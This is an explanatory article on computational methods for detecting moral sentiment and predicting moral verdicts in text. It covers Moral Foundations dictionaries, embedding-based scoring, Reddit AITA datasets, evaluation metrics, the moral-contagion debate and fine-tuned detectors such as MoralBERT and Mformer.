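# Inferring moral sentiment from text and automating judgment of everyday moral situations

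## What is being inferred when a computer reads moral judgment in text?

Moral sentiment inference and moral judgment prediction are related lines of work in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Moral sentiment is the attitude of right or wrong that a text expresses or implies toward something. Researchers have looked for it in tweets, news articles and two centuries of books. Moral judgment prediction means guessing the verdict people would give on a described act or situation. For example, a program might receive a few sentences about a guest who left a wedding early and predict whether readers would blame the guest.

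The field is young and its terminology is inconsistent. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers, the earliest from 2006 and 27 from 2022 alone, and sorted them into 13 kinds of task. They found no definition of the moral terms used in 61 of the papers, and some papers treated "morality", "value" and "moral foundation" as synonyms. This inconsistency matters because the tasks don't all have the same answer. Four are especially easy to confuse: detecting that a text uses moral language, inferring the attitude toward a concept, naming the moral concern that an act violates, and giving a verdict on the act.

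### One sentence, four answers

Take the sentence "I told my sister a secret that a friend had confided to me."

On the surface, the text uses no moral language. Nothing in it praises or blames, and a detector that looks for words like "wrong" or "betrayal" would probably miss it, but most readers would still notice that something moral is going on. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) notes more generally that simple word lists often miss moral judgments that depend on context. Even detection therefore has two possible targets, moral vocabulary and morally relevant content, and a dataset's instructions to its annotators determine which one a program learns.

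Inferring an attitude toward a concept is a different task, because it means studying how a word is used across a whole body of text. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, studied concepts such as slavery and democracy in English books from 1800 to 2000. They asked whether the concept appears in the books as a moral matter at all, then whether it appears as good or bad, and then which kind of good or bad. In their results, slavery starts near the border between virtue and vice and drifts toward vice, while democracy moves from an association with subversion to one with fairness. One could ask the same questions about "secret" or "gossip", but the answers would describe how a period's books use the word, not whether this narrator behaved badly toward this friend.

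Naming the moral concern means deciding what sort of wrong a given act would be. In *Contextualized moral inference*, Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020) use almost exactly this case, "if you tell a secret someone told you", and report that the human category for it is loyalty. But in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) sorted everyday conflicts into 29 types and put "secret violation" under honesty, next to lying and concealment. Both choices seem reasonable, and the answer depends in part on who drew up the categories.

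A verdict says whether the narrator did wrong, and here the sentence hardly supports one. If the friend had confided an affair and the narrator passed it on for fun, most people would blame the narrator. If the friend had confided that she had stopped eating, and the sister is a doctor, many would not. A breach of loyalty is present in both versions. The 369,161 forum posts that Yudkin and colleagues analysed show how loosely the kind of wrong and the verdict hang together. Revealing a secret was among the most condemned of their 29 types, but even for the most condemned type, cheating in a situation of trust, only 45.3% of the verdicts on average went against the narrator, compared with 31% across all posts. (People post when they are in doubt, so flagrant cases are rare in this material and the link may be tighter elsewhere.)

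### Moral Foundations Theory

The categories in most of this work come from Moral Foundations Theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 and developed it with Jesse Graham and others. According to the theory, moral judgment rests on a small number of innate concerns, which cultures build on in different ways. Usually five are listed, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity (also called purity) and degradation. A program that sorts text by foundation therefore has five categories, or ten if it separates virtues from vices.

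Of the 92 papers in the survey by Vida and colleagues, 49 build on this theory. It is popular partly because it came with a ready-made list of words for each foundation, the Moral Foundations Dictionary. The dictionary has shaped what programs look for. Haidt and his colleagues later proposed a sixth foundation, liberty and oppression, but Xie, Hirst and Xu left it out of their study because their version of the dictionary has no words for it.

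Psychologists disagree about which foundations belong on the list. Using data from 25 populations, Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality in *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), which makes six foundations, not counting liberty. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) But *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that the original five hold up in data from 30 societies. Other critics argue that all the foundations reduce to a concern about harm.

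The five foundations may also miss some of what matters in everyday conflicts. Yudkin and colleagues measured how strongly each of their dilemma types correlated with each foundation. The fairness types correlated with fairness, as expected, but revealing a secret had a correlation below 0.1 with every foundation. They measured the foundations with an extended word dictionary, so the weak correlation may reflect the dictionary as much as the theory. Still, a program limited to the five foundations has no separate category for honesty, which is often at issue in everyday quarrels.

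### How a program learns to sort texts

Most programs for these tasks are text classifiers, which take four steps to build. The study by Xie, Hirst and Xu is small enough to follow through all four.

1. Collect labelled examples. A label is the answer attached to a text, usually by one or more human annotators. One of their sets has 132 vignettes, which are short descriptions of a situation written for studies of moral judgment, and the label on each is the foundation that the described act violates.
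2. Turn each text into numbers, since the later steps are arithmetic.
3. Choose a decision rule. One simple rule finds the five labelled vignettes whose numbers lie closest to those of the new one and takes a majority vote among their labels. Another, logistic regression, learns from the examples how much weight each number should have for each category, and then picks the category with the highest total.
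4. Test on unseen texts. A program that merely stored its examples would get all of them right, so its score on them is worthless. Xie, Hirst and Xu cut each set into five parts, trained on four, tested on the remaining one, and rotated until every part had served as the test. With 132 vignettes that means training on about 106 and testing on about 26 at a time.

Much of the progress in the field has come from better ways of turning text into numbers. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts, such as "lie" and "deceive", get similar lists. One can represent a sentence by averaging the lists for its words, but the average ignores word order. "My friend told my sister my secret" and "My sister told my friend my secret" have the same average, although a different person is at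 fault in each. A contextual embedding represents a word or sentence as used in its context, so it can distinguish the two. Language models learn to produce such embeddings from very large amounts of ordinary text, before anyone trains them on moral labels. Yudkin and colleagues used one of these models to turn each forum post into a list of 768 numbers.

In fine-tuning, researchers continue training the language model itself on labelled examples of one task, rather than leaving it unchanged and fitting a decision rule on top. This adjusts the model's internal numbers to help it distinguish, say, loyalty from fairness. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes a detector of moral foundations fine-tuned on news articles and online discussions.

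Zero-shot prompting needs no training examples for the task, which saves the labour of labelling them. The researcher gives a large language model the text, the possible answers and an instruction, and reads the category off the reply. The researcher still needs labelled texts to test how often the replies match what people say, because fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompted models with specialized ones and found that the prompted models missed much of the moral content that human annotators had marked.

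### What the scores mean

Suppose annotators have read 100 posts and marked 10 as moral. A detector flags 8 posts, 6 of which are among those 10.

Accuracy is the share of right answers. The detector correctly flagged 6 posts and correctly left 88 non-moral posts unflagged, so its accuracy is 94%. The majority-class baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer. Here, a program that outputs "not moral" for every post has an accuracy of 90%, so the detector is only four points better than the baseline.

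F1 ignores the easy negatives and looks at one category only. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag (6 of 8, or 0.75), with recall, the share of moral posts that the detector found (6 of 10, or 0.60):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

A program that always answers "not moral" finds no moral texts, so its F1 for the moral category is 0 by the usual convention. When there are several categories, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the plain average, called macro-F1, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

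Kappa corrects agreement for chance. The detector flags 8% of posts and the annotators flagged 10%. If both had handed out their flags at random at those rates, they would have agreed on $0.08 \times 0.10 + 0.92 \times 0.90 = 0.836$ of the posts. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the detector actually fills:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.63$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is also the score of the program that always answers "not moral." Researchers also use kappa to compare two human annotators. When annotators agree only weakly on moral labels, it is unclear what a high score for a program would mean.

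### The forum behind the datasets

Several datasets of moral verdicts come from r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum. Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started it in 2013 to find out whether he had been in the wrong in an argument with female colleagues about the office temperature. By August 2026 it had 24.5 million members. Users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask "AITA?", and strangers reply with a verdict and usually a reason. The verdicts have standard abbreviations, which makes them easy to extract automatically.

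Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, turned 32,766 of these posts into a dataset with 626,714 individual judgments. In the 2,500 posts that they set aside for development, the judgments divide like this:

| Abbreviation | Verdict | Share of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| YTA ("you're the asshole") | narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| NTA ("not the asshole") | other party at fault | 54.4% |
| ESH ("everyone sucks here") | everyone at fault | 4.8% |
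| NAH ("no assholes here") | no one at fault | 8.9% |
| INFO | not enough information | 2.1% |

Translating an abbreviation into a verdict already involves some interpretation. In one example, a narrator said a quick "not interested" and shut the door on a salesman, and all seven commenters replied NTA. The dataset records this as seven votes that the salesman was in the wrong. Perhaps the commenters thought so, or perhaps some only meant that the narrator had done nothing bad and did not consider NAH.

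The lopsided distribution also makes a majority-class baseline essential. Many studies label each post only with its most common verdict, so a verdict with 54% of the votes can become the label on far more than 54% of the posts. Lourie and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.164 on the development posts for a program that uses only how common each verdict is. If that program always answers "other party at fault", it scores zero on the other four verdicts, and its accuracy works out at roughly 70%. An AITA classifier with 70% accuracy may therefore not be using the text at all.

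Reddit's users are young, with 44% of them between 18 and 29, and "asshole" sounds more like a judgment of character than of an act. To check whether these were problems, Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 people, chosen to mirror the US census, to describe a time when they feared they had been in the wrong. Other participants then rated how wrong the behaviour was. The types of situation that the forum condemns more also tended to get higher ratings of wrongness (a correlation of 0.68 across the 29 types). This is decent support for reading AITA verdicts as moral judgments, at least American ones and at the level of types, but much weaker support for reading the verdict on any single post that way.

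### Descriptive and normative claims

"Most people on the forum blame those who pass on a friend's secret" is a descriptive claim about what people judge to be right or wrong, and a count of votes can confirm or refute it. "It is wrong to pass on a friend's secret" is a normative claim about what is right or wrong, and someone can accept the vote count and still reject this claim without contradiction. Vida and colleagues use the same distinction to separate moral psychology, including Moral Foundations Theory, which describes how people judge, from normative ethics, which studies which judgments are justified.

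The labels in the datasets record what people said, so a program's test score is evidence for the descriptive claim that its outputs match a certain group's answers to a certain degree. Lourie and colleagues say explicitly that they work in descriptive ethics, but the outputs do not include this qualification. A classifier trained on forum votes returns "narrator at fault", which is worded as a normative claim, rather than "about 80% of commenters would blame the narrator". Critics of Delphi, a widely discussed model that returns short moral judgments on whatever act a user types in, objected, among other things, that its answers read as rulings even though its developers had described their aim as descriptive.

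## How can moral sentiment be measured from words alone?

The simplest way to measure moral sentiment is to draw up a list of moral words and have a program count how often they occur in a text, which requires no trained classifier. Later methods replaced the counting with distances between word embeddings but kept the lists, so the choice of words still affects the results.

### Counting words from a list

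Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek compiled the Moral Foundations Dictionary for *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), which reports four studies. Liberals in these studies drew mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew more evenly on all five foundations. One study compared sermons by liberal and conservative preachers. The researchers chose words they considered typical of each foundation's virtue or vice, and a program calculated the share of each sermon's words in each category.

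The dictionary is short, with 156 whole words, such as "kill", and 168 stems, such as "killer*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, according to *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*. Matching words this way can produce errors. In "My sister makes a killer lasagne", "killer" matches an entry for harm. It is one of six words, so the sentence scores about 17% for harm, which is probably higher than most war reports score. Such errors matter less in a long text like a sermon. A tweet may contain one listed word or none, and with none it scores zero whatever it is about.

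The sermon result has not held up well. Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, repeated the analysis twice and extended it to six further sets of texts. The replication success rate was 30%, and the effects were 38 times smaller than in the original. This could mean that liberals and conservatives use much the same moral language, or that they differ in ways that word counts can't detect.

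A longer word list catches more of the moral language in a text. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* compares the first version of a list, with about 32 words per category, to a second version with about 210. But the extra words don't help when a word's meaning depends on context, because the program still ignores the words around a match.

### Letting a crowd weight the words

A list like this also gives every entry the same moral weight and usually puts it under a single foundation. In 2021 a team of communication researchers published the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which replaces these yes-or-no assignments with crowdsourced weights. Several hundred Americans read news articles online. For each article, a reader received one of the five foundations at random and highlighted the passages that seemed to reflect it. A word's weight for care is the number of times readers looking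 for care highlighted it, divided by the number of times they saw it. If they saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its care weight is 0.8.

Each of the 3,270 words in this dictionary has five such weights, one per foundation, and five more numbers for how positive or negative the highlighted passages were. To score a text, the program looks up the words it recognizes and averages their numbers.

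In the sentence "The vet refused to kill a healthy dog," the word "kill" raises the care score, which is reasonable. But "kill" mostly appears in grim passages, so the sentence probably also scores as negative, as though the vet had done something cruel. Averaging the word scores doesn't capture how "refused" changes the meaning of "kill."

One test of the new dictionary was how well its scores explained how often people shared news articles on Facebook. The scores accounted for 2.9% of the variation in sharing, compared with less than 1% for either version of the older list. The improvement is small in absolute terms, and sharing is an indirect check on whether a score measures moral content. The new dictionary also isn't fully independent of the old one, because its developers left out any article that contained none of the original dictionary's words.

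Researchers can use crowd weighting with theories other than Moral Foundations Theory. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of highlighting in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* to build a dictionary for a rival theory, which treats morality as a collection of ways to solve problems of cooperation. They compared their dictionary with earlier ones on news, journal entries, presidential speeches, social media and films. Anyone scoring a text has to choose a theory of morality as well as a tool, because a word can count as moral under one theory but not another.

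### Measuring distance instead of counting

Word embeddings offer a way around the problem of short texts, because a program can use them to ask how close a text lies to a moral concept even when the two have no word in common. A method from 2018, called distributed dictionary representation, does this in three steps:

1. Take a few seed words for a concept and average their embeddings. For the virtue side of authority, the seeds are "authority", "obey", "respect" and "tradition".
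2. Average the embeddings of all the words in the text.
3. Measure the angle between the two averages.

If $c$ is the average for the concept and $t$ the average for the text, the score is the cosine of that angle:

$$\text{score} = \frac{c \cdot t}{\lVert c \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two average vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A tweet that mentions "deference" gets a high score for authority even though "deference" is not a seed word.

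However, embeddings represent a word by the contexts it appears in, and opposites often appear in similar contexts. People can show either respect or disrespect to their elders, for example. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, "disrespect" is one of the five nearest neighbours of "respect". The sentence "My son treats his teachers with disrespect" may therefore be close to the virtue of authority, even though it describes the corresponding vice.

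The developers tested the method on 3,000 tweets about donations after Hurricane Sandy struck the United States in 2012. It beat word counting with every set of embeddings they tried. With embeddings trained on Google News, four seed words per category gave an average F1 of 0.496, slightly better than the 0.485 from the full dictionary. With Wikipedia embeddings, both figures dropped to about 0.41. Wikipedia's rules keep opinions out of its articles, which may make it a poor source for learning how people praise and blame. The comparison with word counting may have favoured the method, which measures closeness in an embedding space, because the researchers had picked 2,500 of the tweets for their closeness to a moral category in such a space.

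### Three levels of moral sentiment

Xie and colleagues applied the idea to single words over time, using a separate set of embeddings for each decade from 1800 on. Training gives each set an arbitrary orientation, so a word's coordinates in 1850 and 1950 are not directly comparable. Rotating the sets to align them as closely as possible solves this, so the position of "slavery" can be compared from one decade to the next.

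For any word in any decade, the method has three tiers:

1. Relevance: is the word closer to moral words or to morally irrelevant ones? The moral seed words come from the Moral Foundations Dictionary. The irrelevant ones come from a list of about 14,000 English words that people had rated for pleasantness. Xie and colleagues took the words with the most neutral ratings that were not in the dictionary, as many as there were moral seeds.
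2. Polarity: if the word is relevant, is it closer to the virtue words or to the vice words?
3. Category: which of the ten fine categories (five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice) is it closest to?

All three tiers use the same rule. The program averages the embeddings of the seed words in each class, which gives a central point, or centroid, and measures the straight-line distance from the query word to each centroid. If $q$ is the embedding of the query word and $\mu_c$ the centroid of class $c$, then

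$$p(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{-\lVert q-\mu_c \rVert}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert q-\mu_k \rVert}}$$

The numerator shrinks as the distance grows, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a word lies at a distance of 1.0 from the virtue centroid and 1.3 from the vice centroid. Then $e^{-1.0} \approx 0.368$ and $e^{-1.3} \approx 0.273$, and the probability of virtue is

$$\frac{0.368}{0.368 + 0.273} \approx 0.57$$

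With two classes, only the difference between the distances matters. A word at 5.0 and 5.3 would also get 0.57, although it is far from both groups and may have little to do with either. The relevance tier is supposed to screen out such words, but it relies on relative distance too.

Xie and colleagues tried three rules more elaborate than the centroid rule. One of them, a vote among the five nearest seed words, did a little better on polarity with the larger collection of books. They chose the centroid rule because it was competitive throughout and has no settings to tune.

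### How good are the scores?

To test the method, Xie and colleagues removed one seed word at a time, recomputed the centroids without it and checked whether the program put the word back in its class. They did this with two collections of text. Google N-grams covers about 850 billion words from Google Books. The Corpus of Historical American English (COHA) has about 410 million, from works chosen to keep a balance of genres. The results for the 1990s were:

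| Tier | Guessing at random | Google N-grams | COHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Polarity | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Ten categories | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Xie and colleagues found that the Google accuracies were much the same when averaged over all decades from 1800 to 1999, at 0.82, 0.89 and 0.64.

These figures are well above chance, but they only measure agreement among seed words. The researchers who wrote the dictionary looked for typical, unambiguous examples, and "slavery" or "gossip" may be much harder to place than "cruelty". The dictionary also contains closely related words, so when "killer" is left out, "kill" may still be among the seeds, which makes the test rather easy. For the early decades, the test also relies on the assumption that words marked the same virtues in 1800 as they do today.

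Another problem with the relevance tier is that its irrelevant words are emotionally flat by design, whereas moral words tend to be emotionally charged. A program could get many of the 84% right by telling charged words from flat ones, without separating moral words from other charged words such as "dessert" or "toothache". A fairer test would include pleasant and unpleasant words with no moral meaning among the irrelevant ones.

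Xie and colleagues used the pleasantness ratings again to compare the model with human answers. The model's probability of virtue correlated with the ratings at 0.43 for Google N-grams, over 12,293 words, and at 0.38 for COHA. They did not expect a perfect match, because some things, such as dessert, are pleasant but not morally relevant. The correlation is therefore hard to interpret, since a higher value might mean either that the model measured morality better or that it measured pleasantness instead.

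The most direct test of the model used a 2013 Pew Research Center survey in which people in 40 countries judged whether each of eight topics was morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue: abortion, alcohol, contraceptives, divorce, extramarital affairs, gambling, homosexuality and premarital sex. The share of people who answered "not a moral issue" correlated at 0.43 with the probability the model assigned to irrelevance, and the share who answered "acceptable" correlated at 0.48 with the probability it assigned to virtue.

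This test at least compares the model with moral opinions rather than word lists, but it covers only eight topics. With eight points, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and unrelated numbers would produce one at least as strong as 0.48 roughly a quarter of the time. The model's probabilities for the eight topics all lie between about 0.48 and 0.51, so only their ranking is informative. There is also no strong reason to expect English books from the 1990s to match the opinions of 40 countries in 2013, so a weak correlation might reflect a poor model or just a poor match between the books and the people.

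### What the historical curves show

The method's best-known results are its curves for slavery and democracy. Democracy becomes more morally relevant and more positive over the two centuries, and both trends are statistically significant. Slavery becomes more negative, also significantly, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. But its slope for moral relevance is not significant (p = 0.17). The method therefore gives good evidence that slavery's moral associations in English books got worse, but not that slavery became more of a moral matter. Perhaps it was a moral matter throughout the period, since the campaign against the slave trade was well under way by 1800.

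The movements are small. Xie and colleagues plot them on a scale marked at 0.05 on either side of zero, in log odds, which corresponds to probabilities between about 0.49 and 0.51. Embedding distances often fall within a narrow range, so small numbers can still reflect a real trend, but the curves do not measure the share of writers who condemned slavery.

The results for the ten categories are even less reliable, as one would expect with an accuracy of 0.59. Slavery is closest to cheating in the 1800s and 1900s and to subversion in the 1990s, but never to harm. The earliest category for democracy is subversion in one part of the study and the virtue of authority, nearly the opposite, in another.

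Xie and colleagues also ran the method over the 10,000 most frequent nouns to find the ones that had changed most. Some results make historical sense. "Propaganda" moved most steeply toward vice, with a switch around 1910, and "abortion" moved most steeply toward moral relevance. Others are puzzling, such as the appearance of "cheerfulness" among the ten nouns that moved furthest toward vice. The ten nouns that rose fastest in moral relevance also include "jew", which the method placed in the category of degradation. This presumably reflects antisemitic writing, since the score describes how writers used a word, including their prejudices. The researchers acknowledge that they had no correct answers to check this list against.

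They did find that, in general, abstract nouns moved toward moral relevance faster than concrete ones. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the order of the decades, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a fixed quirk of the embeddings. But this test doesn't show whether moral attitudes changed or the meanings of the words did.

That last confusion affects the whole approach, and "gay" is the clearest case. In the 1800s the word meant something like "spirited", and it came to refer to homosexuality in the 1930s. Its curve for moral relevance rises significantly, but the curve tracks a word whose meaning changed partway through. The rise therefore doesn't show that English speakers began to moralize about homosexuality in the twentieth century, and earlier writers had in fact condemned it under other names. A study of attitudes would have to follow the concept across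 all the words people used for it, which requires knowing the history beforehand.

A change in the mix of books can also look like a change in attitudes. If a collection comes to contain more science and fewer sermons, a word may appear near different words even though attitudes have stayed the same. COHA's balance of genres limits this problem, but Xie and colleagues drew the curves from Google N-grams, which had given higher accuracy.

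### Tracing a change back to its sources

Even a reliable curve of moral sentiment over time wouldn't show why the sentiment changed. In *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change*, Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tried to find the articles that were the source of a change in moral sentiment toward a person or country. For Bill Clinton, for example, they took all the *New York Times* articles that mention him and kept only the sentences about him. They removed function words and words that the centroid rule classed as morally irrelevant, averaged the embeddings of each article's remaining words, and scored the article with the same rule. They then averaged the scores by month to get a curve and used a statistical test to find where it shifted.

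A topic model, which groups articles by the words that tend to occur together, then split the coverage into ten topics. For each topic $o$, the method removes its contribution from the period after the shift and measures how far the score still is from its earlier level:

$$\Delta S(o) = \lvert P_{\text{after, without } o} - P_{\text{before}} \rvert$$

The topic with the smallest $\Delta S$ is the most likely source of the change, since leaving it out comes closest to undoing the change. As an invented example, suppose Clinton's virtue score falls from 0.52 to 0.48. If the score would be 0.515 without the articles on topic A and 0.481 without those on topic B, $\Delta S$ is 0.005 for A and 0.039 for B, so A is the most likely source.

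To explain the real fall in Clinton's score between December 1997 and March 1998, the topic method picked out a topic with the words "intern", "lawyer", "Starr" and "Lewinsky", which is clearly the right explanation. A standard statistical technique for finding influential data points chose articles that had less influence on the score and were less coherent as a group. Across all the events in the study, the two methods chose articles with about equal influence, but the topic method's articles were more coherent.

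In other cases, it is less clear what the score measures. George W. Bush's score fell between August and December 2001, and the method traced the fall to a topic with the words "al Qaeda", "Taliban", "attack" and "hijacker". The topic fits the events, but Americans' approval of Bush rose steeply in those months. His score probably fell because his name appeared next to words for terrible acts that other people had committed. China's score fell in early 2003 because of the SARS epidemic, although an epidemic is not a moral fault. For Saddam Hussein in 2003, the leading topic had the words "Dean", "Lieberman", "Kerry" and "nomination", which belong to the contest to become the Democratic candidate for president. Ramezani and colleagues count all of these as matches with historical events, but averaging the words around a name can't distinguish the person who did something from the person who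 responded to it.

A test against human labels was more encouraging, at least for polarity. Annotators had marked the moral content of 21,482 tweets on six topics, and Ramezani and colleagues compared these labels with the model's scores for 53 people, groups and other entities. The correlation for polarity was 0.81 when the model took the topic into account and 0.64 when it didn't. Correlations were much weaker for some of the fine-grained categories, including harm (0.06) and betrayal (0.13). The researchers make only minimal claims about causes, since a topic in the news is at best a stand-in for the event that changed people's minds.

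### Do moral words make posts spread?

Word lists are easy to apply to millions of posts, and some widely cited claims about social media depend on them. In 2017 William Brady and colleagues reported that moral-emotional words help political messages spread, an effect they called moral contagion. A word counts as moral-emotional if it appears on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. According to the summary of this finding in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, each such word in a tweet about a contentious topic was associated with about 20% more retweets. The proposed explanation is that moral language signals which group the writer belongs to, while emotion motivates people to share the message.

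*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* later found a similar pattern in more than 800,000 Facebook and Twitter posts by liberal and conservative news outlets. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 10 to 17% more shares, for both liberal and conservative outlets on both platforms. The pattern did not hold for emotional words in general, because positive words were associated with fewer shares.

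Burton, Cruz and Hahn questioned the finding in *How Real is Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks?* (2019) and developed the challenge in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (2021). As a deliberately absurd comparison, they tested for "XYZ contagion", in which the number of X's, Y's and Z's in a message predicts how far it spreads. They found it in four of their six collections of tweets. Bownds (2022) quotes the passage in a blog post with the same title as the 2021 paper. The passage lists tweets about COVID-19, #MeToo, the Mueller report and the 2016 US election.

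A significant correlation in social media data of this kind is weak evidence for a psychological cause. The number of Z's in a post can correlate with sharing, though nobody thinks the letter makes readers share it. In a very large sample, almost any small difference passes a significance test, and Burton and colleagues argue that such tests are poorly suited to noisy social media data. Many other things could explain a correlation between letters and sharing. Longer posts have more of every letter and more room for moral words, and posts on a popular topic repeat that topic's vocabulary.

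The word list can also pick up posts that express no moral emotion. In *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (2021), Hendrix gives "fight" and "war" as examples of moral-emotional words. But a post about an actual war may use the word without expressing moral emotion, and it may spread because wars are news. The correlation between such words and sharing would then be real, but it would be a mistake to call it moral contagion.

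Brady and his colleague Jay Van Bavel responded with a meta-analysis, which Hendrix reported on in April 2021. It pooled the available tests of the effect and again linked moral-emotional words to wider spread. Brady, Rathje and colleagues also directly replicated the 2017 study with a sample of 849,266, registering their plan in advance. Registration prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most favorable result, and pooling makes it less likely that a few odd datasets produced the effect. Neither answers the XYZ objection, because if long posts or hot topics explain the correlation, it will turn up again in every new sample. A better test would show people the same message with and without the moral-emotional words and compare how often they pass it on.

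## How well can models detect moral content in posts and sentences?

Word lists and averaged embeddings lose most of the meaning that comes from word order and context, so a program that processes the whole sentence should do better. Most researchers train and test such programs on the same two collections of labelled social media posts.

### Two labelled collections

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, published in 2020, has 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, protests in Baltimore, the 2016 US presidential election, #MeToo, Hurricane Sandy and a set of hateful or offensive tweets. Twenty-three trained annotators labelled the tweets, using the ten virtues and vices of Moral Foundations Theory and a non-moral label. Three to eight of them labelled each tweet, and a majority vote decided the final labels (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023, *What does a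 Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*). A tweet with no majority for any label counted as non-moral. For example, if a tweet had three annotators and one chose harm, another cheating and the third betrayal, it entered the corpus as non-moral even though all three saw moral content in it.

Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) built the second collection, *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, from 16,123 comments in 12 Reddit forums on US politics, French politics and everyday life, including AITA. They trained 27 undergraduates for two months and kept the five who had agreed most with the others and shown the most commitment. At least three of these five labelled each comment. The labels split fairness into equality and proportionality and don't separate virtues from vices. Another label, "thin morality", marks a moral judgment that doesn't clearly belong to any foundation.

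A random sample would have contained too few moral comments, so Trager and colleagues scored all the comments for closeness to moral seed words, using the embedding method from the previous section, and drew half of each group from the top 5%. Moral comments are therefore more common in the corpus than on Reddit, and they probably resemble the seed words more closely. Even so, annotators labeled only 323 comments as purity and 598 as loyalty by majority vote.

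### How far the annotators agree

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, computed annotator agreement for each foundation using PABAK, a variant of kappa. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK equals $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of texts on which two annotators gave the same answer.

| Foundation | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.82 |
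| Authority | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sanctity | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Any moral content | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Annotators of tweets agreed least about authority. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) used a different measure and found low to moderate agreement on the same tweets, with agreement clearly lowest for authority, loyalty and purity.

The Reddit figures for the same three foundations look much better, probably because the labels are so rare there. If two annotators each flagged a random 4% of comments for sanctity, they would agree on $0.04^2 + 0.96^2 = 0.923$ of the comments, nearly always because neither flagged the comment. PABAK would be 0.85, slightly above the real figure for sanctity. Ordinary kappa would be 0 in this example, and Trager and colleagues report that it was low in the real data for most foundations and forums. The bottom row of the table, which covers moral content of any kind, is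 more informative because such content is not so rare. Two annotators agreed on whether a text had any moral content for 67% of tweets and 69% of Reddit comments.

Low agreement affects training because the program receives contradictory examples. Two nearly identical tweets may carry opposite labels if two of three annotators noticed a betrayal in one but only one did in the other. It also affects scoring because the correct answer depends on the rule for merging labels. The Twitter and Reddit corpora use a majority or a 50% threshold, but *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, which describes a widely used detector, counts a foundation as present if at least one annotator marked it. A tweet in which one of three annotators sees harm is therefore labeled "harm" under the Mformer rule but not under the Twitter and Reddit rules.

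### How a fine-tuned detector works

MoralBERT is a typical fine-tuned detector. Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBERT*, started from BERT, a language model with 110 million adjustable numbers, or weights, and trained a separate copy for each virtue and each vice. For betrayal, the training goes like this:

1. The program cuts a post into words and pieces of words, 150 at most.
2. BERT's 12 layers turn them into a contextual embedding of the post.
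3. A small extra layer turns the embedding into two probabilities that add up to 1, for betrayal and no betrayal.
4. The program compares the probabilities with the human label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It goes through all the training posts five times.

The error on a post with label $y$ is

$$L = -w_y \log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the program gave to the correct label and $w_y$ is a weight for that label. The weight matters because only 1,564 of the roughly 36,000 posts in the study carry the label betrayal, and a program could get a low error by hardly ever predicting it. Preniqi and colleagues set $w_y$ to the total number of posts divided by the number with label $y$, so an error on a betrayal post costs about 22 times as much as an equally bad error on another post. This makes the program flag more posts, including more that don't deserve it.

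They also built a version meant to transfer better to new kinds of text. It has a second output that predicts whether a post came from Twitter, Reddit or Facebook, and training adjusts the embedding to make this prediction fail. The embedding should then contain less platform-specific information and more that the platforms share.

Mformer is a set of classifiers built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Its training data are the two corpora and the news articles in which readers highlighted moral passages (see the previous section).

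### Outside the home domain

The transfer version of MoralBERT had an average F1 of 0.48 over the ten categories on held-out posts from the same platforms as its training data. The average fell to 0.24 when Preniqi and colleagues trained the model on Twitter and Reddit posts and tested it on Facebook posts about vaccination.

Besides the change of platform, another possible cause is that the Facebook labels are harder for any program to match. The Facebook annotators agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.32), and GPT-4, which was not trained on any of these labels, also did worse on the Facebook posts (0.25) than on the mixed set (0.31).

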